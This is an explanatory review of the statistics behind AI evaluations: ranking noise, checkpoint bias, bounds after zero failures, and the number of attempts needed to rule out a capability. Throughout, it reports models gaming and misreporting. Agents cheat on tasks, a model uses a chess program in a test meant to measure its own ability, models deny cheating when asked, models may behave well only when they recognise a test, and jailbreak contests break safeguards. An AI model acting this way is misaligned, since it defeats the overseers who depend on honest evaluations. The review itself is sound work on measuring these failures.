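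Lee and colleagues collected results in which UniVLA and π0-FAST score within 0.1 points of each other on two of LIBERO's four suites. On the LIBERO-Plus versions of those two suites, π0-FAST leads by 74.4% to 55.5% and by 72.7% to 36.7%, but over all four original suites, UniVLA leads by 95.2% to 85.5%. Changing the test conditions can therefore reverse the order of robot policies, with score differences far larger than chance would explain. Because these results come from different tests, they don't show how often chance alone has misranked robot policies.

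### Why 10,030 runs are not 10,030 independent tasks

LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants of LIBERO's 40 tasks, about 250 per task, and the standard protocol runs each variant once. Lee and colleagues argue that one run per variant is enough because each original task still gets hundreds of runs. They calculate a standard error below one point for each suite of roughly 2,500 variants. Their argument is right for claims about these 40 tasks under these kinds of changes.

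For a claim about new tasks, the runs can't be treated as independent, because variants of one task tend to succeed or fail together. A policy that can't open a drawer will usually fail whether the light is bright or dim. If results for variants of the same task have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the average is about 13.5 times what it would be for independent runs. The 10,030 runs then provide about as much information as 740 independent ones. Adding more variants of the same 40 tasks could not raise that number above 800.

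Lee and colleagues report that CoTinyVLA beat the strongest larger model on all four suites, by 2.8 to 15.9 points, with every interval excluding zero. For the 2.8-point lead, the interval for new tasks would include zero if the correlation between variants of a task were only about 0.005, unless mostly the same tasks are hard for both models. For the 15.9-point lead, the interval would still exclude zero at correlations up to about 0.2. Neither calculation includes variation between training runs, because Lee and colleagues trained CoTinyVLA with a single seed.

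The overall score also depends on how the evaluator weights the variants. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of variants differs between suites and between types of change, and it counts every variant equally. Zhu and colleagues say they do the same, but all four of their published totals equal the plain average of the seven types to the last decimal place, so they probably weighted each type equally instead.

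This affects a comparison in their table, where the original FastWAM (53.5%) and π0 (53.6%) appear about equal. π0's total comes from another paper, which weighted every run equally. The plain average of π0's seven scores is 56.1%, which would put it 2.6 points ahead of FastWAM. Training data can also differ between papers. Zhu and colleagues tested policies trained only on the original LIBERO, while Lee and colleagues trained theirs on LIBERO-Plus data, so their scores are not directly comparable.

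### Choosing a checkpoint

Robotics papers often test several checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training, and report the best. Chen and colleagues tested three checkpoints per condition, with 20 runs each, and reported the highest score. If all three had a true success rate of 60% and their runs were independent, the highest score would be about nine percentage points too high on average. The actual bias is probably smaller, because the checkpoints faced the same scenes and are likely to succeed on many of the same ones.

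Picking the best checkpoint can also distort comparisons. On a crate-stacking task, Chen and colleagues tested a filter that stops the robot's base from copying the demonstrator's small swaying movements. The three checkpoints trained with the filter succeeded in 8, 8 and 7 of 20 runs, and the three without it succeeded in 4, 6 and 4. The best checkpoints score 40% and 30%, a gap of 10 points, while the averages are 38% and 23%, a gap of 15. In other cases, picking the best could just as easily widen the gap. The researchers published all three counts for this task and state that choosing the best checkpoint biases their success rates upward.

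The TRI team used one fixed number of fine-tuning steps for all hardware tasks and another for all simulated tasks. They had noticed that the best checkpoint usually came earlier in simulation. Fixing the number of steps this way leaves much less room for luck than choosing the best checkpoint separately for each policy and task.

The evaluator can also choose a checkpoint without using the robot, by measuring *validation error*, the difference between the policy's actions and a human demonstrator's in recordings that the policy didn't train on. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this error predicts success in simulation. For five checkpoints that differed only in the number of training steps, ranking by validation error gave the same order as ranking by success rate.

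Among five models trained on different amounts of data, those with lower error relative to the demonstrator's actions tended to succeed less often, and choosing the one with the lowest error would have reduced success by 9.2 points. Huang and colleagues attribute such failures to parts of a movement where precision hardly matters, such as carrying a bottle through the air. Many paths work there, so a good policy can differ a lot from the demonstrator. Their alternative measure counts error only at critical moments, such as the grasp, and allows for small differences in timing. The model it ranked first was the best one in that group and in the other five groups they tested.

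Five checkpoints from one kind of model are limited evidence, and checkpoints saved close together may be harder to rank. But an imperfect choice made this way doesn't inflate the reported success rate, because the test runs aren't used to make it. An evaluator who can afford 60 hardware runs can then use all of them on one checkpoint, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points instead of 20.

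## What safety claims need from repeated runs

Safety evaluations often have to show that a system doesn't do something, and a handful of runs is weak evidence for that. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that it was taking a test of its chess ability, on a computer that had a strong chess program. Astra used the program in all 20 attempts. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five attempts.

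The new wording almost certainly changed Astra's behavior. If it had made no difference, all five clean attempts would have fallen in the second group by chance about once in 53,000 times. But five clean attempts don't show that Astra now rarely uses the program, because a model that still used it 45% of the time would produce five clean attempts in a row about 5% of the time.

Hoang's results are relevant to two claims, a comparison and a limit on a rate. Evaluators also claim that a dangerous capability is absent or that a system behaves consistently.

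| Claim | Quantity to estimate | Bound needed |
|---|---|---|
| One system is safer than another | Difference in failure rates (new minus old) | Upper bound below zero |
| A failure rate is below a limit | Failure rate in the intended use | Upper bound below the limit |
| A dangerous capability is absent | Chance that a skilled user succeeds at least once in k attempts | Upper bound below an accepted chance |
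| A system behaves consistently | Chance that repeated runs of a task agree, or that all k are acceptable | Lower bound above a required level |

These are *one-sided bounds*. A 95% upper bound puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, because a failure rate lower than claimed does no harm. If the estimate is normally distributed, the bound lies 1.64 standard errors above it, instead of the 1.96 used for a two-sided 95% interval.

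### The bound after zero failures

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 runs, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the *rule of three*, and drug regulators use it for side effects that no trial participant had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

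| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For a different confidence level, the evaluator replaces 0.05 with the accepted error. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests reinforcement-learning policies, estimates that it takes about 45 clean episodes to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. The lower bound on the failure rate stays at zero however many clean runs there are, so clean runs can't distinguish a rare failure from an impossible one.

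A plan that allows no failures will often reject a system that is safe enough. If the limit is 1% and the true failure rate is 0.5%, the system has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. An evaluator can choose in advance a larger test that allows some failures. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 473 runs with at most one failure, or 628 with at most two. To give the system with a 0.5% failure rate an 80% chance of passing, the test would need roughly 1,900 runs and allow up to 12 failures.

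*CORE-RL* suggests adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. Giving up early doesn't increase the risk of certifying an unsafe system, but certifying at the first opportunity does. Suppose an evaluator wants to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, and certifies the system after 45 episodes with no failures, after 77 with at most one, or after 105 with at most two. Each rule alone would certify a system with a true failure rate of 5% at most 10% of the time, but using all three raises that to about 18%.

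A low upper bound on the failure rate can still allow many failures in a widely used system. If an agent handles a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day, and about 3,000 clean runs can't rule that out. Even 100,000 clean runs would be compatible with 30 failures a day.

### When many runs share a few scenarios

Suppose an agent completes 25 scenarios 20 times each without a failure. If all 500 runs are independent, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.6%. If each scenario always gives the same outcome, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 11%, the same as for 25 runs. The table shows cases in between, using a *beta-binomial model*, which lets the failure rate vary between scenarios.

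| Correlation between runs of one scenario | 95% upper bound after 500 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 11% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends this kind of model and asks laboratories to publish the correlation. But evaluators can't estimate the correlation from clean runs, because every outcome is the same. They have to take it from earlier tests that included failures. Without such tests, it's safest to report both ends of the range, 0.6% and 11%.

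These bounds apply to new scenarios of the same kind. If the claim covers only the average over the same 25 scenarios, the 0.6% bound is valid even if some scenarios are riskier than others, as long as the randomness in each run is independent of the others. But any one scenario could have a failure rate of up to 14%, because only 20 of the runs tested it.

### Showing that a new system is no more dangerous

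Suppose an old agent leaks customer data in none of 20 runs and its replacement leaks it in three of 20. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.23, so the increase isn't statistically significant. But the 95% interval for the increase runs from about −4 to 36 percentage points, so the new agent could be much less safe. A smaller test would have been even less likely to find a significant difference, so treating non-significance as proof of safety would reward developers for testing less.

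A *non-inferiority test* requires the developer to give evidence that the new system is not much worse. Before the test, the evaluator chooses a margin, which is the largest acceptable increase in failures. The new system passes only if the upper bound on the increase is below the margin. Unlike an equivalence test, this test sets no limit on how much better the new system may be.

If both agents fail 5% of the time and the margin is 2 percentage points, each agent needs about 1,470 independent runs for an 80% chance of passing. The margin also needs to be justified, because an increase from 5% to 7% means 40% more failures.

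*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, shows why a comparison is sometimes unavoidable. If none of 1,250 patients had a liver problem, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the rate. But the planners expected about 16 cases in such a population anyway, so they added comparison groups. They also planned a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1.05 times the comparison group's rate, and gave its power as 80%. That seems far too optimistic, because at their assumed rate of 0.5% the treated group would have about six cases, and the upper bound on the ratio would typically be around 2.

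Showing that one system is safer than another takes many more runs than putting an upper bound on a single system's failure rate. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to bound a model's harm rate at 1%, but that detecting a reduction from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per model.

When both systems attempt the same pass-or-fail tasks, *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives a lower bound on the improvement that doesn't assume a bell curve. It multiplies a lower bound on the share of tasks where the two systems get different results by a lower bound on how strongly those results favor the new system. Suppose the results differ on 40 of 500 tasks and the new system does better on 32 of those. The measured improvement is 4.8 percentage points, but the lower bound is a little over 1 point at 95% confidence.

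### Which cheating rates Gray Swan's tracker can separate

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant of a scenario ran five times. It gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%.

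If each scenario had one variant, each model would have 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Astra's score is a multiple of 0.8%, but 4.1% isn't, so some scenarios probably have several variants. The interval for Opus 5.5 is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs.

The table gives each gap in standard errors under two assumptions. In the first, every model's score is as precise as one from 140 independent runs. In the second, each scenario always gives the same result, so there are effectively only 25 observations. A gap of 1.96 standard errors is significant for a pair chosen in advance. The Bonferroni correction for all 190 pairs among 20 models raises that threshold to 3.65.

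| Pair | Scores | 140 runs | 25 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.8% and 4.1% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 4.1% and 8.0% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 0.8% and 8.0% | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 | 4.1% and 14.1% | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.9% and 62.8% | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 | 4.1% and 50.9% | 10.3 | 4.3 |

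The gap between the best models and the worst two is significant even under the second assumption. Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 is not significant under either assumption. The drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is fairly convincing for these scenarios, if someone chose that comparison in advance, but much less convincing for new scenarios. These calculations are rough, especially for scores near zero. A paired test on the results for each scenario would probably find significant differences between more models.

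Astra's score also doesn't show that it cheats less than 1% of the time. A score of 0.8% could mean that it cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario and in no other run. One case in 125 independent runs gives an upper bound of 3.7% on the cheating rate.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used more runs in its July 2026 tests of cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports 67 cases in 475 runs for GPT-5.4 (14.1%), and rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. All five rates are consistent with 475 runs per model. If the runs are independent, only the difference between the highest and lowest rates is significant after correcting for ten pairwise comparisons. That difference would also lose significance if clustering by task raised the variance by about a quarter.

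### Why an average can hide the failures that matter

An agent that behaves well in 99 runs and deletes a company's database in the hundredth can still have an excellent average score. Trimmed averages are even worse at revealing rare failures, since the interquartile mean drops the lowest-scoring quarter of runs. Evaluators can use several other statistics instead, which measure different things.

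The chance that all k runs are acceptable, pass^k, shows how a small failure rate adds up over repeated runs. An agent that fails 1% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 independent runs without a failure. But pass^k doesn't distinguish minor failures from disastrous ones.

A worst-case measure uses the scenario with the highest failure rate, but the highest observed rate can be misleading. If an agent fails 4% of the time in each of 25 scenarios and runs each one five times, there is a 99% chance that at least one scenario will show a failure rate of 20% or more. An evaluator can instead require the agent to pass a separate test for every scenario. For a 1% limit, that takes 299 runs of each scenario without a failure, or 7,475 in total. The evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of scenarios, because the agent would have to pass all 299 runs of any scenario above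 the limit by luck.

A severity-weighted measure multiplies the chance of a violation by its average severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) assigns weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 to violations of low, medium and high severity. An agent with low-severity violations in 8% of runs therefore gets the same score, 0.98 out of 1, as one with high-severity violations in 2% of runs. If the low-severity violation is a clumsy reply and the high-severity one is exposing a customer's data, many companies wouldn't accept the second agent in place of the first.

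The severity weights matter a lot because severe incidents are rare. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labeled 1,373 of them minor, 618 significant and 121 severe, and most of the rest negligible. Severe incidents make up 16% of the total harm if minor, significant and severe incidents have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, but 62% if the weights are 1, 10 and 100. The complaints are unverified and come from people who chose to post them, so they can't provide failure rates.

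Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would hide rare but serious harm. They treat any decline in safety as violating a separate constraint. This is sensible, but evaluators still need enough runs to check a constraint on a rare event.

### Measuring consistency

Rabanser and colleagues measured 12 aspects of reliability in 15 models released over about two years. They used 165 GAIA tasks and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, excluding 24 τ-bench tasks with known errors. Each agent ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model had that setting. The researchers also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed data formats and asked agents how confident they were. A language model judged whether agents had broken rules, for example by charging a customer the wrong amount.

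Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, and agents that could solve a task often failed to do so every time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. However, five runs of each of 26 tasks give only 130 runs. Even if none of them had a severe violation, the 95% upper bound on the rate of severe violations would be 2.3% if the runs were independent and 11% if each task always had the same outcome.

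For a task with an observed success rate of p, the consistency score is (2p − 1)². It is 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, says an earlier formula gave zero to any task whose runs weren't unanimous. The new formula fixes that but overstates consistency when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because its observed success rate varies by chance.

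On average, a measured score from five runs equals 0.2 plus 0.8 times the true value. The lowest score in the tracker, 0.55, therefore corresponds to a true value of about 0.44. The order of the agents doesn't change, since they all had five runs, but their scores aren't comparable with scores from 20 runs.

A consistent agent can still be unsafe or unskilled. For example, an agent that leaks data on every run is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent in the tracker solved 16.7% of tasks but had a consistency score of 0.80, higher than the 0.71 of an agent that solved 71.1%.

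*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how consistently four small open models refuse harmful requests. Each model answered 876 requests 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labeled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, it changed across the five seeds for 5% to 12% of requests.

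That measure grows with the number of runs. If a request gets an unusual answer 5% of the time, five runs will show a change 23% of the time and 20 runs will show one 64% of the time. The judge also causes some of the changes. For one model, 32% of requests changed label under one judge and 27% under another. In the detailed analysis of that model, the changes were concentrated in ambiguous cases. By Larsen's definition, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

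Larsen's stability index is the share of answers with the most common label. It suits claims about consistency, but labeling each request by majority vote would be a poor safety test. A request that gets a harmful answer in 30% of attempts would usually count as refused, however many times the evaluator repeated it.

### Showing that a capability is absent

Someone who wants to misuse a model can try again after a refusal. To support a claim that the model can't help with something dangerous, evaluators therefore usually need to estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts, where k is the number of attempts a determined user could make. Reporting the best of several attempts exaggerates an agent's ordinary performance, but the best attempt may be what matters for a safety claim. This assumes that the user can recognize a success or do harm without recognizing it.

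The chance that an attack succeeds depends heavily on k, the number of attempts. The Gray Swan tracker puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4%. If attempts were independent, the chance would be 13% after ten attempts and 51% after 50. Under the same assumption, 299 clean attempts bound the success rate of one attempt at 1%, but a user with 100 attempts could still have a 63% chance of success. To bound that chance at 5%, an evaluator would need about 5,840 clean attempts, or 59 clean sets of 100.

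*Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that attackers in Gray Swan's public contests caused a policy violation about once every 25 chats, but eventually broke each of 50 agents. In the company's November 2026 contest, 2.8% of 5.7 million messages broke a model's safeguards. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, any participant would have an even chance of succeeding within about 24 messages. But participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, and only 1,179 of the 4,508 ever succeeded. Some probably sent very few, but skill must also matter a great deal. An evaluation with unskilled attackers can therefore seem reassuring no matter how many attempts they make.

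*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts a lower bound on how many responses a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. The bound holds for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. A company could use such bounds to limit repeated requests.

To interpret a failed attack, the evaluator also needs to know how often the attack would succeed against a model that has the capability. Kaur calls for a *positive control*, a test of the same attack on a model known to have the capability. Suppose a team of experts breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a new model, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because the team fails on 90% of acceptable models and only 10% of unsafe ones. If the team instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only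 1.5. The evaluator therefore needs the attack's success rate against both unsafe and acceptable models.

Kaur counts a new attempt only when another person or a fresh run starts from the beginning. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has made one attempt.

### What laboratories and agencies disclose

Kaur's preliminary review covered nine public safety disclosures about leading models. Only one result included both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of tests, and none included the correlation between related tests. Without both counts, a reader can't calculate even the simplest bound on the rate of harmful outcomes.

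A safety claim needs to specify whether its failure rate is per prompt or per response. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts, or 1.2% of prompts (exact 95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But the researchers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many were worse than the refusal. If one such response was enough to count a prompt, the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users, could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

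The US standards agency NIST presents its counts of agents cheating in evaluations as what its current tool detected, not as absolute claims about any model, because the number of samples differed between tasks and models. NIST also warns that its search could have missed cases, although people checked every one it reported. Separately, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy on similar new questions. The same distinction applies to failure rates, so a safety report should state whether its bound covers failures on the benchmark itself or on similar new tasks.

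### Errors that more runs leave in place

A grader that misses failures makes every upper bound on the failure rate too low. If it detects only half of them, 299 runs with no recorded failures put the upper bound on the true failure rate at 2% rather than 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises checking how thoroughly a study's investigators looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero.

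Cheating is a common reason for grader error in agent evaluations. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, once per combination, and audited all 1,518 records. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Repeating the tests would have made the 41.5% estimate more precise without removing the cheated passes from it. Under the strictest warning against cheating, 14 models had no cheated passes, but with only 23 runs per model, the upper bound on each model's rate of cheated passes is 12%.

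Asking a model whether it cheated is no substitute for an audit. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models in AISI's tests would not admit to cheating when asked. Kapoor and colleagues searched agents' logs and found agents looking up benchmark answers online and paying for flights with the wrong credit card. An evaluator also has to decide what counts as a failure. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably treat the chess program as part of its ability, in which case the first 20 attempts weren't clearly cheating.

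Repeating unrepresentative scenarios doesn't help either. Kaur compared the wording of two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. By one measure, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. But a clean result doesn't limit how often the model could fail on requests unlike those tested, unless there is another reason to expect the model to behave similarly on both.

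A model may also behave differently in deployment than in tests. If it behaves well because it recognizes a test, it will probably do so in every run, so additional clean runs add almost no information about its behavior in deployment.

The working environment can matter just as much. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer could test such an agent alone thousands of times, correctly measure a low cheating rate, and still badly underestimate how often it would cheat in a team.
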